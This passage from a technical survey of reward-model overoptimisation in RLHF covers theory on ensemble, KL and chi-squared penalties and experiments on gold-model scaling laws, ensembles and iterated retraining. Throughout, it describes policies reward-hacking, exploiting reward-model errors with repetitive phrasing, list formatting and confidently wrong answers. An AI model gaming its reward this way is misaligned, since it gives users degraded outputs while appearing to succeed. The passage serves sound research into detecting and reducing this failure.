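All the pessimistic rules rank C, the worst response, first. They subtract nothing from C because the ensemble members agree about it, and they push B, whose true value might be 3, below the mediocre A. Only the optimistic rules favour B, and they do so because the members disagree about it. None of the six rules flags C as a bad response.

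The variance penalty can also push a response's value below every score it received. With β = 0.5, λ rises to 1 and B's value falls to −2.44, although no reward model scored it below −1. The exact formula gives −0.54, and it can never go below the lowest score because no reweighting of the scores has an average that low. With the variance penalty, B's value is below −1 at any β below 0.8, and at β = 0.1 it is −17.8. The bonus can likewise push a value above the highest score, as it does for B at β = 1, where it gives 3.32. Both errors come from treating two clusters of scores as a normal distribution, and they are largest at the small values of β that exploration methods tend to use.

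Hahami and colleagues point out this excess pessimism but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of p. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%. With so few scores, the exact formula also tends to overestimate r̃, and a single low score can determine its result when β is small. Stopping the penalty at the lowest score still seems sensible for an ensemble that splits like B's.

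### A guarantee for linear rewards

The true reward is not guaranteed to lie within an ensemble's spread. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind for a simpler reward model. The proof assumes that the true reward is θ* · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ* is an unknown list of d weights. A reward model has this form if developers train only the last layer of a network and freeze the rest.

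Plain maximum likelihood chooses the weights θ̂ that make the labels most probable. With d features and n comparisons, its error is at most about √(d/n) times a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B, so √(d/n) alone falls to 0.1 only after about 410,000 comparisons. The bound also covers error only in the directions in which the compared responses differed. If both responses in every pair had the same value of some feature, the comparisons contain no information about its weight.

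Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic version has three steps:

1. Take the set of all weights θ that lie within the error bound around θ̂.
2. For each policy π, find the lowest average reward Ĵ(π) that any θ in the set gives it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest Ĵ.

Let J be the true average reward, p* the best policy and p the chosen one. The shortfall is

J(p*) − J(p) = [J(p*) − Ĵ(p*)] + [Ĵ(p*) − Ĵ(p)] + [Ĵ(p) − J(p)]

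The middle bracket can't be positive, because p has the highest Ĵ. The last bracket can't be positive either, as long as the set contains the true weights, because Ĵ is then the lowest of a set of values that includes the true one. The shortfall is therefore at most the first bracket, which depends on how uncertain the reward of the best policy is. Compared with the shortfall decomposition for exploration, pessimism removes the term for overrated responses, which training tends to inflate, but makes the term for underrated responses larger.

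The guarantee for cautious methods needs data that cover only one good policy. Plain maximum likelihood needs much broader coverage, because any poorly covered response might get too high a score and be chosen.

Zhu and colleagues show the difference in an example with four responses and two features that matter, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
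|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between y₁ and y₂, which differ only in the second feature. The other is between y₂ and y₃, which differ only in the first. Although y₂ is a point worse than y₃, it has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight and picks y₁ or y₂, which loses at least a point. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is, because the added comparisons are all between y₁ and y₂.

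The pessimistic version penalises y₁ and y₂ heavily because only one label gives information about the first feature. The reward of y₄ depends only on the second feature, which the other n − 1 comparisons determine. The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even though no comparison included y₄.

That last point depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the two features interacted, the score of y₄ would be an extrapolation that the method treats as well supported. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a curvature term that doesn't shrink as n grows. They also warn that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. An ensemble penalty is based on the same idea as the theorem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

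The set of plausible weights also accounts only for error from chance variation in the n labels. If the labellers consistently overrate the first feature, their labels follow some other weights θ′. As n grows, the set shrinks towards θ′ and eventually excludes the true weights, after which the last bracket can be positive.

### Penalising distance instead of disagreement

The KL penalty works differently from an ensemble penalty. It doesn't estimate how uncertain each response's reward is and simply charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that it charges too little for the moves that matter most. Their argument uses a coverage coefficient:

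C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π

C(π) is 1 for the reference policy. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability q, then C(π) is 1/q.

Suppose the learned reward r̂ has a mean squared error of ε² on responses from the reference policy. Its average error on responses from π is

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r| ] ≤ √C(π) · ε

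by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. (Huang and colleagues state this for differences in reward, since comparisons determine nothing else.) The coverage coefficient therefore says how far accuracy on ordinary responses carries over to a new policy. It is also, apart from a constant and a factor of two, the chi-squared divergence between π and the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty thus charges for the very quantity that limits the reward error. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, which grows slowly even when the ratio is enormous.

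If rewards span R points, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. Suppose the reference policy gives C from the example above once in 10,000 samples and otherwise gives A, and the ensemble's mean reward is one point higher for C than for A. With β = 0.1, the best policy for that mean gives C 69% of the time under the KL penalty alone and about 0.09% of the time under both penalties.

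This kind of caution works on C, unlike the ensemble's, because it doesn't depend on the members disagreeing. But it would hold back an excellent new response just as strongly.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref) as its implicit reward, χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), with a cap on the resulting differences. They assume, as Xie and colleagues do for XPO, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward and that the class Π of possible policies contains the regularised optimum. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall against any comparison policy π* is then at most a constant times

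V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where V_max now bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the coverage of π* appears. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. The ideal β depends on C(π*) and on the true reward, so nobody knows it in advance. A β chosen without this knowledge still gives a guarantee, but with C(π*) in place of its square root.

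An example from the χPO paper shows what the guarantee leaves out. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 1/2, half the time. Two other responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one is worth 1 and the other 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears among n labelled pairs, and then it is impossible to tell from the data which is better. χPO still comes within about 1/√n of the safe response, for which C = 2. With a KL penalty and β at or below 1/(2 log n), a policy trained on the wrong guess about which is better gives the response worth 0 about half the time or more.

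χPO's guarantee says almost nothing about the response worth 1, for which C = 2n. Finding such responses is the whole purpose of exploration. Pessimism guarantees a result close to the best policy that the data cover well, which may be far below the best policy there is.

Optimism and pessimism are less symmetrical in these proofs than in ensemble formulas. Cen and colleagues' VPO becomes pessimistic when a sign in its objective is flipped. Huang and colleagues prove that pessimistic objectives of this type can fail to give single-policy guarantees unless the policy class is convex, a condition real language models don't meet. They call this surprising because XPO, which uses the opposite sign, doesn't need convexity.

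### When the reward model is simply wrong

χPO's theorem has the same weakness as the linear one, in that its labels must reflect the true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given, whatever caused its errors. Their ε² is its mean squared error against the true reward on the reference policy's responses, so it includes any bias in the labels.

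They first prove a limit on what any method could achieve with such a reward model. For any coverage level C* from 16 up to the largest that the reference policy allows, there is a case in which a policy with coverage at most C* beats the method by at least

¼ · √C* · ε

With a typical error of 0.01 and C* = 10,000, that loss is a quarter of a point, which is a lot if rewards run from 0 to 1. A small error on ordinary responses can therefore still lead to a large loss after optimisation, and no better algorithm can rule this out. Ruling it out would require a more accurate reward model or a reference policy that gives good responses more often.

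Best-of-n can do as well as this limit allows, but only if n is chosen carefully and the ratio π*/π_ref is bounded for every response, not just on average. Beyond a critical n, its true reward declines. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also samples many responses, but it accepts and rejects them in a way that imitates a chi-squared penalty. It achieves the best possible guarantee when the ratio is bounded only on average, and drawing more samples doesn't make it worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

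This is the most useful guarantee for developers with biased labellers, because the bias counts towards ε and the bound stays valid. But developers can't measure ε, so they still have to guess how strong the penalty should be. Held-out comparisons come from the same labellers and share their bias, so a reward model's error against the true reward can be much larger than its error on those comparisons.

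### Heavy-tailed errors

How badly a KL penalty fails depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

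Suppose that a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Those responses score 1,500 on average, so this adds about 15 points to the average reward. Raising the share that scores above 1,000,000 to 0.001% adds the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, raising either share to the same level would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

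If the extreme scores are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can gain almost no true reward, however high its learned reward is. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. They think real errors probably violate the independence assumption.

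A chi-squared penalty is much harder to get around in this way. The second policy has the lower KL divergence, but its chi-squared penalty is larger because its coverage coefficient is about 100 million, compared with about 100,000 for the first. As long as the errors have finite variance, the inequality above limits how much a policy can gain from them.

It's not clear that current reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, despite a KL divergence of 13 nats.

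The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward rules out this failure in its strict form, and the proofs for χPO and InferenceTimePessimism already assume bounded rewards. But even with a cap, a KL penalty allows the factor exp(R/β), which was enough to make C the usual answer in the example.

### Optimism while labels arrive, pessimism at the end

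The two sets of proofs suggest being optimistic when choosing responses for labelling and pessimistic when choosing the policy to release. None of the theorems above covers this combination, so it is worth testing on the example.

If we leave C aside for now and treat the five scores for B as equally likely to be right, releasing A is worth 1, while releasing B untested is worth 1.4 on average, with a 40% chance of −1. If labellers can determine B's value first, developers release B when it is worth 3 and A otherwise, for an average of 2.2. The gain comes entirely from being able to drop B after a bad result. Labellers should need few comparisons to determine B's value, because B should win 88% of comparisons with A if it is worth 3 and 12% if it is worth −1.

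Pessimism during data collection would miss this gain because it ranks B last, so B might never be labelled. Optimism at the end would release B untested. That could be reasonable on averages alone, but the variance bonus values B at 3.32, which is far too high.

If C is available again and B turns out to be worth −1, C has the highest remaining score, so the policy tries it next. The ensemble predicts that C will beat A in 73% of comparisons, but C wins only 12%, and the new labels reveal the error. The bonus plays no part in this correction, because it is zero for C. The correction happens because people label whatever the policy currently favours, as they would under passive exploration. If B is worth 3 instead, the policy may settle on B, in which case C's score may stay wrong but does no harm.

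All this works only if trying a bad response does little harm. That is plausible when a paid labeller reads the response, and less so when a user who asked for medical advice does. The labels must also arrive before training has reinforced the response much, and enough of them must go to the uncertain responses. An optimistic reward estimate can still be wrong when the labelling budget runs out, so the last step needs its own caution.

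That final caution has to account for what exploration found. Suppose B proves excellent but the original reference policy gives it once in 10,000 samples. A chi-squared penalty measured from that policy would keep B almost as rare as before, and the labels would have been wasted. Developers should instead measure the penalty from the data they collected. If a quarter of the labelled responses were B, its coverage coefficient relative to those data would be 4, not 10,000. But χPO's theorem assumes that both responses in every pair come from one fixed reference policy, so it doesn't strictly apply to data from a policy that changed as the labels came in.

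Zhu and colleagues' method adapts more naturally, because each new comparison shrinks the penalty in the direction it tested. They note that the same calculation can guide data collection by selecting the pair of responses whose features differ in the least-covered direction. This rule selects pairs only for uncertainty, while an optimistic rule also requires that a response might be good, so it uses fewer labels on obvious nonsense.

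The division of labour also requires a labeller that doesn't share the ensemble's mistakes. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels and also scores C at 2, more exploration makes the ensemble's members agree more closely on that score, and the pessimistic choice at the end is even less likely to reject C.

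## Experiments with a simulated human

The proofs bound how much a policy can lose if its reward is wrong by a given amount. Experiments are needed to measure how wrong real reward models are and how soon optimisation exploits their errors. Using human labellers for this is expensive, because small differences in quality take many labels to detect and each training run must be measured at many points. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the labellers with a network that could score any number of responses. Most studies of overoptimisation have since used some version of this design, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

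### The gold-model design

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The experiment treats the gold model's score as the true reward. A policy writes pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score is always labelled as preferred. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimise the policy against one small model, using PPO or best-of-n, and track the gold score during optimisation.

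One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter reward model, the best of 10 responses by learned reward was "A sponge", which had a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

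### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the initial policy. The constant a is the gain in gold score per unit of d before errors dominate, and b describes how strongly those errors lower the score as the policy moves away from the initial policy. (The original letters are α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Both constants depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

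For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

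Gao and colleagues also interpret the two constants. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in learned reward is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the learned reward but never falls, so such noise can lower a but can't cause the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to rules that work in the training data but fail beyond it, such as "longer answers are better". On this reading, b measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, and a reward with a lower b is more robust.

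### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were more robust. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a was nearly the same for every size, while b fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data above that threshold. Extra training on the same comparisons was no substitute for new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

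A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the reward model sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty reduced how far the policy drifted but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it fits the theoretical argument that a KL penalty is too weak on the policy changes that matter most. They also found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so KL values can't be compared between the two methods.

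### Ensembles under best-of-n

A larger reward model must start from a larger pretrained model, which may be costly or unavailable. An ensemble only needs the same small model fine-tuned several times. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble, like a larger reward model, reduces overoptimization.

The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. Reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters were trained on responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. One version of the training data kept the gold model's labels, and another flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people.

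They first reproduced the overoptimization of single reward models, then ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours. With the 44-million-parameter models, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%).

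A percentage gain in a reward depends on where the scale puts zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. Coste and colleagues counted how often the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's response to the same prompt. With noisy labels, the results were:

| Reward-model size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
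| 44 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, the ensemble mean does nearly as well as the variance penalty, so most of the benefit at n = 12,500 seems to come from averaging the five models. Under PPO, where the policy can move much further from the reference policy, the penalty adds seven or eight points.

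### Ensembles under PPO

In PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimization and gave better final policies than the other methods, but the gold score still declined eventually. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. The cautious policies remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

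They tuned these settings on the gold score, which developers working with human labellers don't have. In the main comparison, each method used the KL coefficient that gave it the best final gold score, and the variance penalty was λ = 0.5, which had worked best under best-of-n. Most reasonable values of λ worked well, though. The theoretical default, λ = 1/(2β), doesn't look like a reliable guide here, since at a KL coefficient of 0.01 it would be 50, a hundred times the value they used.

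Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the policy trained on the mean and rose only slightly with the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it was much higher from the start, and it then grew by about 2.5 times under the mean and by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. A policy penalized for variance should produce less of it, so the growth under the mean, which has no term for disagreement, is more informative. Optimizing the mean led the policy to responses that the members disagreed about, and keeping it away from them improved the gold score, so disagreement was a useful warning of error in this setting.

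Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Coste and colleagues don't explain why, but one would expect diminishing returns if the members share much of their error. If half of each member's squared error is common to all of them, averaging three members leaves 67% of it, four leaves 63% and five leaves 60%, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Four may be too few, or more than enough, for reward models that differ from one another in other ways.

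On one sample question, the variance penalty removed an obvious exploit but did not make the answer true. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided this repetition, but it placed Seattle–Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south of downtown.

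### Later studies and larger models

These reward models were small even for their time, but the basic finding has held up in later work that used the design with larger models and other training methods. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended this work to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for length did not eliminate the overoptimization.

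Dai and colleagues measured the reward model's loss of accuracy directly. They collected the responses that a policy produced during training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They called a response unsupported if it contained any token that they estimated would never appear at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of supported pairs, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58% of unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so test accuracy described the reward model fairly well at the start but poorly later.

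Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since provided one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score at each step. This peak grew in line with √log M, as their theory predicted. The growth is slow, since √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when M increases 500-fold. Its exact form is less certain, because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The gold scores were also visibly skewed in the prompts they examined, so the law seems to hold even when scores depart somewhat from the normal distributions the theory assumes.

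*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a more surprising result. Its judges are language models that read two stories and pick the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the judges' training data. The judges, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then labelled new pairs of stories to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters with online DPO.

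At every model size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold evaluator more often on held-out pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold evaluator gave higher ratings to the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately. With 4-billion-parameter models, the reasoning judge's policy peaked at a rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, while the other judge's policy peaked at 961. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained, more accurate version.

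Each judge is a fixed automated labeller, and fresh labels from it did not prevent the decline. The comparison is less clear as evidence about reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold evaluator answers immediately, so it may share quirks with the judges that did better. Raychev and colleagues followed up with a different learned judge, but the results were inconclusive.

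Accuracy was already an unreliable guide to robustness in the smaller experiments. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. But among Coste and colleagues' five 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were.

The two 2026 studies confirm that the problem exists at larger scale, but they used single reward models or judges, so they don't test whether ensembles still help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did test ensembles. It used small models, but its setup had a feature that the original design lacked.

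### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues trained each reward model once and never updated it. Gao and colleagues did work out what retraining might achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Retraining would then add b · d · log k to the gold score, so each extra round would add less than the one before. The second round would add 0.69 · b · d, and the fourth would add 0.29 · b · d.

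Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of a cycle like the one Bai and colleagues used, with Coste and colleagues' gold model in place of the crowdworkers. The first round's policy fell to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats, while the scores of the fourth round's policies stayed positive. Most methods improved little after the third round, which is at least consistent with the logarithm. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best approach was to train the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the fine-tuned model each round.

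When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy did not recover. Its responses had lost their variety, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. This supports the condition that labels must arrive before training reinforces the errors.

The ensembles combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, their mean did no better than the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, both the mean and the minimum improved a lot and came close to the results from pooling all the data. Pooling accurate new labels, when they are available, may therefore provide much of the benefit of an ensemble. This experiment doesn't settle whether ensembles whose members share the same data would still help with regular retraining, a question Coste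 and colleagues had asked about their own ensembles.

### Limits of a simulated human

A gold reward model and the reward models trained on its labels are the same kind of network, so the same features may be easy for both to learn. This would make gold preferences easier to learn than human ones. Gao and colleagues list this correlation as a reason their results might not transfer. They also note that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

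The riddle is an example of such a mismatch. The best of 30,000 responses described a pothole, and it counted as an improvement in the experiment because the gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge".

The simulated noise is also easier to handle than real labelling errors. Coste and colleagues flipped labels regardless of what the responses contained, so a reward model doesn't learn a consistent false rule from the flips, whereas it would from biased labellers. The 75% gain with noisy labels therefore shows only that ensembles work well with inconsistent labellers.

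Neither of the original studies used an exploration bonus. Their policies reached unusual responses only by sampling and by following the learned reward. An optimistic method would need disagreement among the ensemble's members to indicate which labels are worth collecting. However, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. The uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' actual errors, and they thought this was partly because every member had started from the same language model.

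## Experiments on human preference data

Human labels differ from a gold model's labels in ways that randomly flipping the gold model's labels doesn't reproduce. Raters skim, and many take the same shortcuts. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to test whether an ensemble could pick out the comparisons most worth labelling.

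### Choosing which comparisons to label

Every member of the ensemble started from the same 417-million-parameter language model. Each member got a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the labels collected so far. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and revealed the human choice for one of the pairs, continuing until it had 4,096 labels.

One version chose the pair on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another used Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and follows that member's scores. A third chose the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, regardless of disagreement among members. None of these rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random.

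To test whether disagreement was a poor guide or all the pairs were about equally informative, Gleave and Irving trained a stand-in labeller on all the human data and used it to label the training data for new ensembles. This gave them the right probability for every pair, so they could measure each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as it predicted, but its disagreement was a weak guide to where it was wrong.

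Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had used a similar rule in video games and simulated robotics without a common pretrained model, and it improved efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks.

The test covered only one kind of text, and the algorithm could choose only from existing pairs. An exploring policy generates new pairs, which Gleave and Irving acknowledge could be more informative. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using disagreement to select existing pairs than against exploration.

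### Twenty-five reward models per task

If a shared starting point is the problem, ensemble members with different pretraining should disagree more usefully. Few researchers can test this because it means pretraining several language models from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues tested it in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five of Google's T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They changed only the random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

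There were three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, with human comparisons of summaries
- replying as a helpful assistant, with the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected
- summarising news articles without factual errors, with a reward model trained to judge whether one text follows from another

The third task doesn't use preference comparisons, but its reward can still go wrong under optimisation.

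In the first two tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, so that the models' scores would be on a common scale.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. Those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

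The reward models agreed much less on optimised outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choice with the others. With the largest models, randomly sampled summaries scored 0.67 on average. The chosen summaries scored 2.88 under the reward model that chose them, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. The gain over a random summary was therefore only about 76% as large under the models with different pretraining as under the model that made the choice. For the smallest models the figure was 80%, so making the models larger didn't remove the disagreement.

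Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 64 43% of the time when they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time when they didn't. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that fine-tuning alone gives too little variety. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models further, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and tested them with best-of-n. The win rates below are how often the chosen response beat a response from the initial fine-tuned policy. They are for the largest reward models, with each ensemble's scores averaged.

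| Reward used for choosing | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining reached 85.0% on summaries and 79.2% on replies, about as good as a single 3-billion-parameter model. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute for a gain of this size, and few developers already have five comparable ones.

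Combining the ensemble's scores more cautiously added little. On summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the lowest score gave 88.3%, both slightly below the plain mean. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models. As in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n results, most of the benefit seems to come from averaging.

Differences in pretraining counted for more under reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO roughly to convergence at several strengths of the KL penalty. These are the scores that a larger reward model gave the resulting summaries when the policy had trained on 770-million-parameter reward models:

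| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning, mean | Different pretraining, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

With the weakest penalty, overoptimization appeared for the single model and for the ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but not for the ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. The smallest reward models were too poor for either ensemble to compensate. At a penalty coefficient of 0.01, their policies scored −1.78 with the single model, −1.31 with the fine-tuning ensemble and −0.82 with the pretraining ensemble, each worse than the barely changed policy at 0.3.

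All these scores and win rates come from T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter reward model. It was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second evaluator, PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model that was not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 compared each response with one from the initial policy eight times in each order, and the majority vote determined which response won.

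PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single reward models. The advantage of pretraining the ensemble members differently was significant for best-of-64 summaries but not for best-of-32 replies. In the reinforcement-learning runs, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policy moved further from the initial one, which indicated more reward hacking than T5-XXL's ratings did. T5-XXL had been trained on the same preferences as the reward models and rated the policies too highly.

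However, the experiments did not include human comparisons of the final outputs. Although the first two tasks used human labels, the estimates of the true reward still came from models.

### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the policies' outputs. They found five recurring patterns that ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining had failed to prevent.

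On the assistant task, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the human comparisons, about 8% of preferred replies and 8% of rejected ones were lists, so a developer checking the data for a simple bias towards lists would have found none.

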